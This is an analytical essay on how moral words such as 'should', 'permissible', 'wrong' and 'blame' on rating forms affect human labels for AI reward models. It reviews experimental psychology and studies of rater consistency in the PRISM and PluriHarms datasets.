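"The assistant should refuse" can be read either way. On the deliberative reading, the assistant has something close to a duty to refuse and fails if it doesn't, although Schroeder's deliberative "ought" doesn't always imply an obligation. On the evaluative reading, it would be best if the assistant refused. A rater who thinks the assistant merely carries out its training, without any real say, could accept the evaluative claim and reject the deliberative one.

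The two readings can also recommend different replies. In a case from the philosopher John Horty, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent with $5 can keep it or gamble it for a chance to win another $5. The best outcome is that the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be that the agent gambles. It doesn't follow that the agent ought to gamble, because the agent could lose the money. The accurate letter (B) might be a similar gamble. The best outcome is that the user sends it, but the user could instead delete the sentence about the theft and be left with a well-written deception. A rater who thinks about the best outcome will choose (B), and one who thinks about the assistant's decision might choose (C).

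Schroeder traces the two readings to two different grammatical structures, which linguists dispute. Kaufmann reports evidence from Hindi and Icelandic that modal verbs of this type have a single structure, in which "ought" applies to a whole state of affairs, and considers the evidence for a second one weak. The two readings could then be one meaning combined with different standards. In either case, a bare "should" on a rating form is unclear, and a developer could avoid this by asking explicitly about the assistant's duty or about the best outcome.

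Permission similarly applies to a particular person. "The governor may shake hands with the prisoner" and "the prisoner may shake hands with the governor" describe the same handshake but give permission to different people. Likewise, a rater might think it permissible for the user to ask for a flattering letter but impermissible for the assistant to write one. The form needs to specify whose action the rater should judge.

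### Why blame is not on the scale

The words in the chain from "must" to "may" compare an option with its alternatives, and they apply before anyone has acted. Blame falls outside that chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) describes it as a response to a moral agent because of something objectionable in the agent's actions, attitudes or character, so a rater asked about blame has to judge the agent as well as the act.

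Blame also comes in degrees, whereas on the account above an act is either permissible or not. Blame should be in proportion to the offence, so forgetting a friend's birthday deserves some annoyance but not the end of the friendship. What the agent does afterwards can matter too, because someone who already reproaches themselves may deserve less reproach from others. If the assistant wrote the misleading letter and apologised in its next message, a rater might lower the blame score without thinking any better of the letter.

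An excuse can remove blame for an impermissible act, as when the agent was coerced or, through no fault of their own, didn't know what they were doing. The reverse is also possible. The encyclopedia's entry on supererogation cites Horgan and Timmons, who hold that inconsiderate behaviour can be blameworthy even when it violates no duty. A rater could therefore find a curt refusal permissible and still blame the assistant a little for it.

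Philosophers don't agree on what blame is. Some think it is a judgement about the agent, others an emotion such as resentment, a changed attitude to the relationship, or a form of protest. A score from 0 to 10 could record any of these, or something else. J. J. C. Smart distinguished blame from "dispraise", which is only grading. In his example, someone writing a letter of recommendation can criticise a young philosopher's writing without blaming the philosopher for it. Raters who spend their days grading AI outputs may well use a blame scale for dispraise, to mark down a bad reply.

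Finally, blame presupposes certain abilities. When people say that a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour, they mean only that it caused the damage. Philosophers dispute exactly which abilities an agent needs to deserve blame, but they include reflection, deliberation and decision-making. Philosophers also disagree about whether children and psychopaths have the necessary abilities, and raters may reasonably disagree about whether AI systems do. A rater who thinks that an AI lacks them should enter 0 for every reply, however bad. In the dataset, that 0 would look the same as a 0 for a faultless reply or for a harmful reply with a good excuse.

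### One rater's labels for the job reference

Suppose that the rater who judged the three replies earlier thinks that honesty is required of the assistant, that a usable letter is desirable, and that the assistant knew about the theft. The table adds a "must" question to that rater's labels, and a row for the belief that an AI can't deserve blame:

| Question | Letter as asked (A) | Accurate letter (B) | Refusal (C) | Ranking that the labels support |
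|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the assistant do this? | No | No | No | None |
| Should the assistant do this? | No | Yes | No | B above A and C |
| Is it permissible? | No | Yes | Yes | B and C above A |
| How much blame, from 0 to 10? | 6 | 0 | 1 | B above C above A |
| The same, if the rater thinks an AI can't deserve blame | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

A rater with these beliefs would answer "no" when asked whether the person should refuse and "yes" when asked whether refusing is permissible. If a hundred raters all shared these beliefs, the two questions would produce unanimous but opposite labels for the refusal, with no mistakes in either set.

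A defender of the single-judgement view can reasonably reply that the first four rows all fit one ranking, with (B) at the top and (A) at the bottom, and that the questions differ only in where they set the cutoff. McNamara's own account uses a single ranking of acceptable worlds, and if raters keep to one standard, "should" and "permissible" needn't involve two kinds of moral judgement.

But whether a rater says the assistant "should" give a reply depends on the alternatives. If we remove the accurate letter from the form, so that the assistant can only comply or refuse, the same rater now says that it should refuse, although the rater's opinion of refusing hasn't changed and the "permissible" label for refusing is still "yes". A threshold model with one cutoff for "should" can't produce that switch, because in such a model a reply's label doesn't depend on the alternatives.

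Asking about blame can distort the data more, because it can reverse the ranking of two replies. Now suppose the user hid the theft from the assistant. A rater who judges by the actual facts may still say that writing the flattering letter was impermissible and that refusing was permissible. But the assistant's ignorance excuses it for writing the letter, so the rater gives the letter 0 for blame and still gives the refusal 1 for being unhelpful. The same rater has ranked the replies in opposite orders on the two questions, and no shift of cutoff can explain that.

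### Whether raters follow these distinctions

All of this describes a careful rater with plenty of time. Paid raters may get through many items an hour, and they could well treat every moral word as asking "is this bad?" O'Hara and colleagues found similar averages for "wrong" and "forbidden", which would fit that. If raters don't distinguish between the words in practice, analyzing what the words mean reveals little about real labels.

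Ordinary usage gives the objection some support. "You ought to keep your promise" sounds like a statement of what a person must do. McNamara replies that "ought" keeps its weaker meaning there, and that the sentence sounds strong only because people know that promises are binding. "You ought to give more to charity" doesn't sound as strong. McNamara may be right about the word's meaning, but that doesn't help a developer much, because a rater who reads "should" next to a serious harm will probably think about what is compulsory. The theory isn't settled, either. *Weak Necessity*, a chapter on words like "ought", calls their relation to "must" "a considerable challenge" and treats necessity as a matter of degree.

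However, linguists inferred these distinctions from what speakers accept, as with the sentences about Mary's cat. When a theory doesn't match how speakers understand a sentence, linguists count that against the theory. For example, people who hear "you may take an apple or a pear" conclude that they may take either one. Classical modal logic doesn't support that inference, and Kaufmann lists this as a problem for the logic.

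Experiments also suggest that people notice differences in strength between moral words. Malle, in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, reports four studies in which people consistently agreed on grades of prohibition, with "frowned upon" weaker than "unacceptable" and "unacceptable" weaker than "forbidden". This counts against the idea that moral words are interchangeable. It doesn't favour the distinct-judgements view over its rival, though, because a single scale of disapproval with several cutoffs would produce the same order. Raters may also recognise that one word is stronger than another and still give the same answer whichever one they are shown.

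O'Hara and colleagues didn't test "should" or "permissible". A direct test would ask the same rater, about the same case, both "Should the assistant offer the accurate letter?" and "Is it permissible for the assistant to refuse instead?" Raters who treat "should" as "must" will rarely say yes to both. Giving a second group the case without the accurate letter as an option would show whether "should" depends on the available alternatives, as the semantic account predicts, or works as a fixed cutoff.

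## The evidence that people judge acts and blame agents differently

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people judge how wrong an act was separately from how much blame the agent deserves. A difference in average ratings can't refute the view that both ratings express a single judgement, because people could be applying a different threshold to each word. But the view can be refuted by a change of ranking, since if someone thinks one driver did something more wrong and another deserves more blame, "wrong" and "blame" can't both be measuring the same attitude.

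### A test with two drunk drivers

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drink together at a bar, drive home drunk and lose control on a slippery road. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. The two men seem to have behaved equally wrongly, yet giving them the same punishment doesn't seem right.

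These reactions suggest that people make two separate judgements, but they don't prove it, because a single attitude could also produce them. Suppose a rater disapproves of Peter slightly more than of Hal. On a yes/no form, the rater may say that both men acted wrongly but that only Peter is blameworthy, if "blameworthy" requires stronger disapproval than "wrong".

The test becomes decisive if Hal has drunk two more beers than Peter. A rater who judges wrongness by the drinking and blame by the death will say that Hal did something worse but that Peter deserves more blame. No cutoff can produce this change of ranking. Ideally, every rater would answer both questions about both drivers. Comparing the averages of two separate groups is riskier because averages, like the percentages of raters who condemn a reply, can reverse order even when no individual's ranking has changed.

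### Beliefs, desires and outcomes

Cushman's experiments independently varied whether an agent expected to cause harm, wanted to cause it, and actually caused it. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She does or doesn't think the heat will burn her partner's hand, and does or doesn't want it to. The partner either suffers a burn or happens to let go in time. The combinations give eight versions of each story, and Cushman wrote eight stories.

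Each participant read all eight stories, each in a different version, and answered the same question about each on a seven-point scale. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the agent's behaviour was, and another rated how much blame the agent deserved. Two more groups rated how much the agent should be punished, and where the behaviour fell between "permissible" and "forbidden". The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings that each factor explained:

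| Question | Agent expected harm | Agent wanted harm | Harm happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome explained about seven times as much of the variation in blame as in wrongness. The overall levels of the wrongness and blame ratings didn't differ significantly, so the gap wasn't due to one word being harsher. When Jenny meant to burn her partner and failed, the failure reduced her blame more than it reduced the wrongness of the act. When she meant no harm, an accidental burn raised blame more than wrongness. If raters had simply applied a different cutoff for one word, all the ratings for that word would have shifted in the same direction.

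Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) state that blame and punishment in Cushman's study depended more on the agent's mental states, and wrongness and permissibility more on the harm, but the percentages show the opposite. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026), which also reviews later research, correctly reports that people "privilege mental states" when they judge wrongness, and give outcomes more weight when they judge blame and punishment. Blame in Cushman's data still depended mostly on the agent's mind, with expectation and desire together explaining 63% of the variation.

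Cushman didn't test whether the factors ranked differently for wrongness and blame, but the percentages imply that they did. The three factors had almost purely additive effects, and in a balanced design like this one, a factor's share of the variation is proportional to the square of the difference it makes to the ratings. Wanting the harm therefore made √(21/3), or about 2.6, times as much difference to ratings of wrongness as causing it did. For blame, causing the harm made √(22/13), or about 1.3, times as much difference as wanting it.

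In one case, Jenny wants to burn her partner but doesn't expect to and doesn't. In another, she means no harm but burns her partner by accident. The first case should get higher wrongness ratings, and the second should get higher blame ratings. A reward model trained on the blame ratings would therefore learn to rank the two cases in the opposite order from one trained on the wrongness ratings.

This inference rests on group averages, since nobody answered both questions. It also involves an odd pair of cases, because people rarely want a harm they don't expect. In a more ordinary comparison, the same arithmetic ranks a failed deliberate attempt above an innocent accident on both questions. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the field, reports that people consistently use that order for both wrongness and blame, with intentional harm at the top and harmless behaviour at the bottom.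 The choice between "wrong" and "blame" would then reverse the order of only a minority of cases. It probably matters least when raters see only a reply and not its consequences, and more when they review a finished task in which something has gone wrong.

Another of Cushman's findings is harder to explain with one scale of disapproval. In a third experiment, when Jenny failed to burn her partner, the partner picked up a different piece of hot metal and was burned anyway. People blamed Jenny much less than when nobody was hurt, although she had done the same thing. Their wrongness ratings were only slightly lower.

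A fourth experiment found the same effect in prison sentences. A runner tries to kill a rival by sprinkling poppy seeds on the rival's salad, wrongly believing the rival is fatally allergic to them. In one version, the rival is unharmed. In the other, the rival dies from an allergy to hazelnuts that happened to be in the salad. When the rival died, 34.5% of participants gave the runner no prison time, compared with 19.5% when the rival lived. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%.

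Cushman proposes that people make moral judgements by two processes. One starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, while the other starts from an action and examines the agent's state of mind. Judgements of wrongness and permissibility rely on the second process, and judgements of blame and punishment rely on both. When people identify the hazelnuts as the cause, some stop there and never consider what the runner intended. If that is right, "blame" and "wrong" differ in the reasoning they prompt, not in how strict they are. However, the sentencing experiment used only one pair of stories, and Cushman leaves its all-or-nothing pattern for further research.

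### Malle's four kinds of judgement

Malle's review sorts moral judgements into four kinds, which differ in what people judge and in the information they use:

| Kind | Typical words | What people judge | Information they use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Bad, negative | Anything | Behaviour and outcome |
| Norm judgement | Permissible, forbidden, should | An intentional action, usually before anyone performs it | The action |
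| Wrongness judgement | Morally wrong, immoral | An intentional action that someone has performed | The action and the agent's mental states |
| Blame judgement | Blame, reproach | A person, for an intentional action or for unintended behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, causation, intention, mental states, and whether the agent could have prevented the outcome |

The agent's reasons help distinguish the second kind from the third. "Attendance is required" applies to everyone, whatever their reasons for staying away. Wrongness depends more on why someone acted. It is wrong for a father to hurt his daughter, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot to prevent an infection. Blame depends on the most information and also applies to accidents, for which people ask whether the agent could and should have prevented them. Malle bases some of these distinctions on experiments and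 offers others as speculation.

The evidence for separating "permissible" from "wrong" is fairly weak. In a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues, 65% of people said it was permissible for a person to divert a runaway train, killing one to save several. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35% of a second group should have called the diversion wrong, but 49% did. A lower cutoff for calling something wrong would explain that gap as well as a different kind of judgement would. Also, only the "wrong" group learned what the person had decided before judging it.

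People's explanations in that experiment are harder to reconcile with the single-judgement view. Those who judged permissibility mostly cited good or bad consequences, while those who judged wrongness referred more to norms and to the agent's mental states. But someone explaining why an action is permissible may naturally mention its benefits, whatever produced the judgement.

Rankings change more clearly when the question is about the person instead of the act. In a 2013 study that Malle cites, people thought stealing a dead chicken was more immoral than having sex with one, but they considered the sex stronger evidence of a bad or abnormal character. Kupfer and colleagues describe a milder case, in which people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with the executive's own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, though they considered neither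 request wrong. Raters could similarly rank replies differently depending on whether they are asked if a reply is wrong or what it reveals about the assistant.

Malle also offers an explanation for why outcomes affect blame more than wrongness. Questions about wrongness usually name the agent's behaviour, whereas questions about blame name the agent. "How much blame does she deserve for what happened?" is ordinary English, but "How wrong was what happened?" isn't, and Malle found no examples of the second phrase in a corpus of a billion words. Malle doesn't consider this a flaw in the experiments, because people use the two words to judge different things. For someone writing a rating form, the words around "blame" may therefore matter as much as "blame" itself.

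### Judging the lucky and the unlucky side by side

Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like Hal and Peter's, in which something outside the agents' control seems to affect how we should judge them. In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) asked how many people judge such agents differently. In their main story, two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna's son drowns, while Beth's is still standing there when she returns.

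In one study, 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers on four questions. Anna and Beth got identical ratings from 89% of people for wrongness, 87% for blame and 96% for permissibility, but from only 64% for punishment. The figures were similar when 320 people read a second story, about two toymakers who don't test their paint for lead: 89% for wrongness, 83% for blame, 90% for permissibility and 55% for punishment. These results suggest that people's judgments of blame are more like their judgments of wrongness and permissibility than their judgments of punishment, whereas Cushman had found that blame went with punishment.

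In the bath study, 36% of people distinguished between the mothers on punishment and 11% on wrongness. Since each person answered all four questions, at least 25% must have distinguished between the mothers on punishment while rating their behaviour as equally wrong. These people did not rank the mothers in opposite orders on the two questions. Their equal ratings for wrongness could even be an artefact of the scale, because someone who had given Beth the maximum could not rate Anna higher.

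Kneer and Machery's next study largely removes that worry. They asked another 89 people directly whether Anna and Beth were equal. For both wrongness and blame, 87% agreed, as did 82% for permissibility, but only 52% agreed that the mothers deserved the same punishment. The limits of a rating scale can't explain the difference, because nobody rated the mothers separately. A developer could reasonably treat "wrong" and "blameworthy" as interchangeable for such a comparison, but not "deserves punishment".

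The results changed when people read about only one of the mothers. Those who read about Anna gave harsher ratings than those who read about Beth, by 0.44 standard deviations for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment. The difference for permissibility, 0.26, wasn't statistically significant. The outcome affected ratings of wrongness about as much as ratings of blame, which again conflicts with Cushman's results.

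Kneer and Machery traced much of this effect to negligence. In a further study with 566 people, those who knew that the child had drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who knew that he was safe. The first group also agreed more strongly that the mother should have seen the danger, so the same behaviour looked more careless to them. *They should have known better*, a pair of studies about a driver, similarly found that the outcome had only a slight effect on blame and wrongness, mostly through perceived negligence, but a substantial effect on punishment. Blame also depended on whether the driver had caused the harm, and wrongness on what the driver intended, so people still didn't use exactly the same information to answer the two questions.

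The wording of the blame question may account for part of the disagreement with Cushman. Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserved, without saying for what. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", which directs attention to the act and away from the drowning. This can't be the whole explanation, since their punishment question named the same act and people still took the outcome into account. The effect of the wording would be easy to test by asking one group about blame for the act and another about blame for the outcome.

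These studies also suggest that the format of a rating task affects how much the choice of word matters. Raters who compare two cases side by side can see that the cases differ only in luck, and most then disregard it, though the majority is much smaller for punishment than for the other questions. Raters who score one case at a time cannot make this comparison. Haste may also increase the influence of outcomes. Kupfer and colleagues report that people under mental load judge accidental harms more harshly, even though they still recognize them as accidental. Paid raters who work quickly through single items are therefore closer to the conditions in which outcomes influence judgments.

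### "Should", "permissible" and the law

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal ran the experiment that comes closest to covering all the words in dispute. They thought that O'Hara and colleagues had dismissed small differences too quickly, and that "permissible" might make people think of the law and "wrong" might make them think of morality. They paid 660 people 20 cents each to judge dilemmas in which an agent could commit a smaller moral violation to prevent a greater harm.

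Each participant read one of five dilemmas in three versions. One described the sacrifice as legal, another described it as a crime that carried four years in prison, and the third didn't mention the law. For each version, participants judged whether the sacrifice was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible and unacceptable, whether the agent should make it, and whether it was the best action. They gave all six answers on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant stronger condemnation of the sacrifice.

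"Should" and "best action" produced harsher answers than the other four terms. Malle's review cites the same experiment as finding no difference in average ratings, even for "should", but Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal clearly report one. They suggest that these two questions draw attention to the calculation behind the sacrifice, and that people answer harshly to avoid seeming cold. A simpler explanation is that the words mean different things. Someone can think a sacrifice is allowed without thinking the agent ought to make it, so "should" is easier to reject than "permissible". On either explanation, the harsher averages are evidence that the ratings shifted, not that their ranking changed.

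Participants condemned the sacrifice more when it was illegal, whichever term the question used. In the analysis by participant, condemnation averaged 3.35 when the sacrifice was legal, 3.90 when the story left out the law and 4.37 when it was a crime. The effect was largest for answers about impermissibility, where legal status explained 3.1% of the variation (η² = .031), compared with 1.5% to 1.8% for the other terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal describe this as an effect of almost twice the size. But the share of variation grows with the square of the difference in ratings, so the law probably moved the "impermissible" answers about 1.3 to 1.4 times as far as the others.

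The three versions ranked in the same order on all six terms, so the wording didn't change the ranking here either, though it could for other cases. If raters give the law more weight when asked what is "impermissible", they might rate a mild but illegal act as more impermissible than a nastier legal one, but less wrong. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal didn't include such a pair. For the job reference, the pair would be a reply that breaks a company rule but harms nobody and a reply that misleads someone without breaking the rules.

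Even the extra weight on the law is uncertain. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal analysed the data once by participant and once by dilemma. In the analysis by participant, a model in which the law's effect depended on the word did better on one standard measure of fit, but a model without that dependence did better on another. In the analysis by dilemma, the best model included only the law, so the result may not carry over to other dilemmas. The participants also saw all six words and all three legal versions, which must have made the study's purpose fairly obvious. A rater who sees only "impermissible" might not think of the law at all.

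Besides reversing Cushman's result, the paper says that O'Hara and colleagues gave each participant a randomly chosen term for each dilemma, but they reported that each participant used the same adjective for all 15 cases. People who use only one adjective can't contrast it with another, so this design could have hidden distinctions they would otherwise have made.

Other evidence on "should" points in the opposite direction. According to Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal, *Do as I say, don't do as I do* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2015) found that more people think a runaway trolley should be diverted than think diverting it is permissible. If so, some people break the principle that "should" implies "permissible". A fixed difference in strictness between words can't explain why "should" is harder to endorse in one study and easier in another.

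Gold and colleagues' main finding is a related gap between judging and acting. They staged trolley problems in a laboratory with small but real economic losses. Participants could save five people by clicking a switch that diverted the harm to one other person, or by dragging that person into its path. Moral judgements of the two methods differed, but people's decisions didn't. Gold and colleagues suggest that people can see an action as the right one and still feel that it involves something discreditable, and that people also act for reasons other than morality. A rater's answer to "What would you do?" is therefore a poor substitute for a moral label.

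An earlier pair of experiments from the same group asked the same people what an agent should do and what was morally right. In the hypothetical half of *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (2014), 1,215 people judged someone who could redirect a train, or a ball in a game show, so that one person suffered a loss instead of five. In the train story, people were more favourable to intervention by a passenger than by a bystander. But in the game show with large prizes, they were more favourable to intervention by an audience member than by a contestant. Answers to both questions showed this reversal, as the single-judgement view predicts.

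When the researchers staged the game for real, the agent's role affected judgements of what the agent ought to do but not judgements of what was morally right. This suggests that the two questions measure different things, but the pattern could have arisen by chance, and it doesn't show that anyone ranked two cases in opposite orders.

Uncertainty about "should" and "permissible" can also affect comparisons between groups of raters. Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012) found that 81% of Americans and 63% of Russians said the agent should divert the trolley, while 52% of Chinese respondents agreed that diverting it was "morally permissible". They interpreted the gap as a cultural difference. If "permissible" is easier to endorse than "should", asking everyone the same question would have widened the gap. If it is harder to endorse, as in the result that Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal attribute to Gold and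 colleagues, the translation could have produced some or all of the gap.

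## The view that the question creates the answer

In one experiment people were less willing to endorse "should" than "permissible", but in another they were apparently more willing. On the constructed-preference view, this inconsistency is not very surprising, because many people have no opinion about an unfamiliar dilemma until someone asks for one. For example, a rater can answer a question about whether an AI may write a flattering reference for someone fired for stealing, even if they have never considered it before.

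### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for this view in 1964, using interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. People's 1956 and 1958 answers predicted their 1960 answers equally well. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better.

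Converse explained this by dividing the public into a core whose opinions never changed and the rest, who answered as if tossing a coin. If the core makes up a share s of the public, and opinion is evenly split, the correlation between answers in any two rounds of interviews is s, however many years apart they are. This model fitted the question on private business almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. Researchers call the answers of people without a real opinion non-attitudes. The model fitted the remaining questions less well, probably because a few people really had changed their minds.

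A rater with a constructed preference has a real preference, but forms it from whatever the question makes prominent rather than at random. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, bases this idea partly on experiments in which people choose between two bets and also put a price on each. In a typical pair, one bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while the other offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both pay about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Both tasks measure which bet the person values more, so a fixed preference should give the same order each time. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if their order depends on the method used to measure them.

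Given these reversals, even a change of ranking between "wrong" and "blame" doesn't establish that people hold two separate judgements. They may hold neither, and just think about the outcome when they read "blame".

Non-attitudes and constructed preferences also affect a reward model differently. Suppose that 60% of raters have a view on the job reference, and that 80% of those prefer the accurate letter (B) to the letter as asked (A). If the other 40% choose at random, (B) wins 68% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5), and its lead in the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 1.39 points among raters with a view to 0.75 among all raters. If the wording instead makes all the undecided raters think of the user's wishes and choose (A), then (B) wins only 48% and falls behind.

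### Sorting labels by their consistency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, apply these ideas to AI training data. They argue that developers should find out whether a label reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with other labels. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type | What the rater is doing | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
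|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering only because the form requires it | Very different scores for identical content | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a preference from whatever stands out | Different scores when only the wording changes | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task, or understanding its terms differently from other raters | A high score for an obvious failure, or groups that read a term differently | Fix the form or screen the raters |
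| Genuine preference | Expressing values or tastes | Similar scores across occasions and wordings | Train on it |

To tell them apart, a developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two replies, or compare a rater's answers on several items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues usually treat scores within 15 points of each other as consistent. The tests rest on an assumption:

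P(same answer under both conditions | the rater has a preference) ≈ 1

The assumption that people with firm attitudes answer consistently is reasonable when the same item is shown twice, but doubtful when the question is reworded. If people need a stronger objection to choose "forbid" than "not allow", a person with a firm attitude can answer the two questions differently, and the test would wrongly classify that attitude as constructed by the question.

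Consistency can also hide a problem, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass every consistency test while answering different questions. The same goes for a rater who always takes "should" to be about the company's rules.

### Forty-four cases in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' replies from 1 to 100. They used a numerical measure of text similarity to find pairs of nearly identical prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs, or 19.9%.

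That figure is a poor estimate of how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 pairs, 65 had identical replies. The other 71 had different replies, which may well deserve different scores. The paper's appendix applies the same similarity cutoff to 43,933 pairs and reports a rate of 55%.

The researchers then kept only the 44 cases with the same prompt, reply and model. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

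These proportions don't apply to PRISM as a whole, because the sample included only inconsistent cases. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, so the sample provides very little evidence about moral labels. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine someone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings, which helps explain why they classified all 18 cases of generic content as non-attitudes. But a rater might have given a greeting a low score for a reason that isn't visible in the prompt and reply, such as something earlier in the conversation.

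### Seven pairs in PluriHarms

The second dataset is closer to moral judgement. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The scale ran from a question about the weather in Seattle to one about trafficking children. A language model had written the prompts at graded levels of harm, and an algorithm selected mostly borderline ones.

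No rater saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity cutoff to 0.70, which gave them seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings. In 35.7% of the rating pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. But the researchers judged that four of the seven prompt pairs differed in substance. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records grades and the second asked what personal details the school keeps. A rater who scored the second prompt 20 points higher would be responding sensibly but would still count towards the 35.7%.

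In the other three pairs, which were supposed to be equivalent, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points and another 12.5% by 16 to 30 points.

| Subject of the pair | Average harm ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
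| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The most extreme case was a pair of prompts about a nuclear reactor. One asked for steps to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The other asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0. Ghafouri and colleagues regard the two requests as identical in content. A score of 0 for the second is hard to defend, but a rater could reasonably think the first sounds like sabotage and the second like reckless operation.

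A single researcher decided which pairs of prompts were equivalent, and oddly counted two about Goldman Sachs as a match. One asked which degrees are common among senior executives, and the other asked where the chief executive went to college. These questions are equally harmless, but they are different. Leaving them out raises the share of large differences from 16.7% to about 23%, so including them didn't exaggerate the result.

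A bigger problem is that nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how far scores would have moved with no change of wording. The app prompts suggest they might have moved a lot. More than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points, but the averages were almost equal because the changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. The 15-point fall in the average for the reactor prompts looks more like a real effect of wording, or of meaning.

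Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts when few people rated each one. The appendix gives counts of 17 and 11 flipped prompts, and only their sum is roughly 18.6% of the 150. The filter measured how much a rater's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, not how sensitive the rater was to wording. Li and colleagues had deliberately made those prompts differ in harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary. A rater who gave every prompt 95 would look perfectly consistent, which probably helps explain why the "consistent" raters' harm scores averaged 13 points higher. The flipped labels are therefore good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but they give little reason to think the discarded ratings were meaningless.

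### What this means for "should" and "permissible"

All PluriHarms raters used the same harm scale, so the study varied the wording of the items but not of the question. An additional survey of 15 people did change the question once, from how much they "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it, but the published results concern two pairs of reworded prompts.

The paper's advice to developers lists "Rate the harmfulness of this prompt" and "How dangerous is this prompt?" as a valid pair for testing consistency, because both supposedly ask for the same thing. Someone who holds the distinct-judgements view could object that an insult is harmful but not dangerous. The objection is much stronger for "should" and "permissible", because a rater with settled views can answer no to one and yes to the other.

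The PluriHarms results make it more plausible that question wording affects ratings. If raters' scores for borderline requests change this easily, a different moral word in the question could probably change them too. But the results don't show how large the effect would be, or whether "should" would produce harsher labels than "permissible".

### Inattention, noise and averaging

Another possible explanation is that some raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the PluriHarms data exclude people who failed attention checks, and that the rest could tell clearly harmful prompts from harmless ones. They argue that carelessness should have affected these obvious cases too, not just the reworded pairs. That isn't quite convincing, because a tired rater can recognise an extreme case at a glance and still answer a borderline one carelessly. One rater gave 100 to a prompt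 about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version, which looks at least as much like a slip as a sign that the rater had no attitude.

Another reply is that reward models already allow for noise, and that errors cancel out when there are enough labels. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that these errors won't cancel out because they systematically follow surface features of the text. Their own data only partly support this. Averaging removes nearly all of the instability for the app prompts but leaves a 15-point gap for the reactor. The researchers are open to noise models that represent such effects explicitly, though a developer would first need to know which features cause them.

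Models trained on human feedback also work well in practice, which might suggest that the labels are good enough. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this objection but don't claim to have answered it. The errors may be harmless in ordinary use, or models may learn the right patterns despite them. The people who evaluate the finished models may share the raters' errors, in which case good evaluations would be weak evidence that the labels are sound. The researchers also didn't test whether filtering labels by consistency improves a reward model.

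### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question exactly is the best way to find out how much people's answers change when the wording doesn't. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in, for example, how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two studies, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout changed so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

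Participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three clear cases and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. Haste doesn't seem to be the reason, because answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer on average. Participants also had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time.

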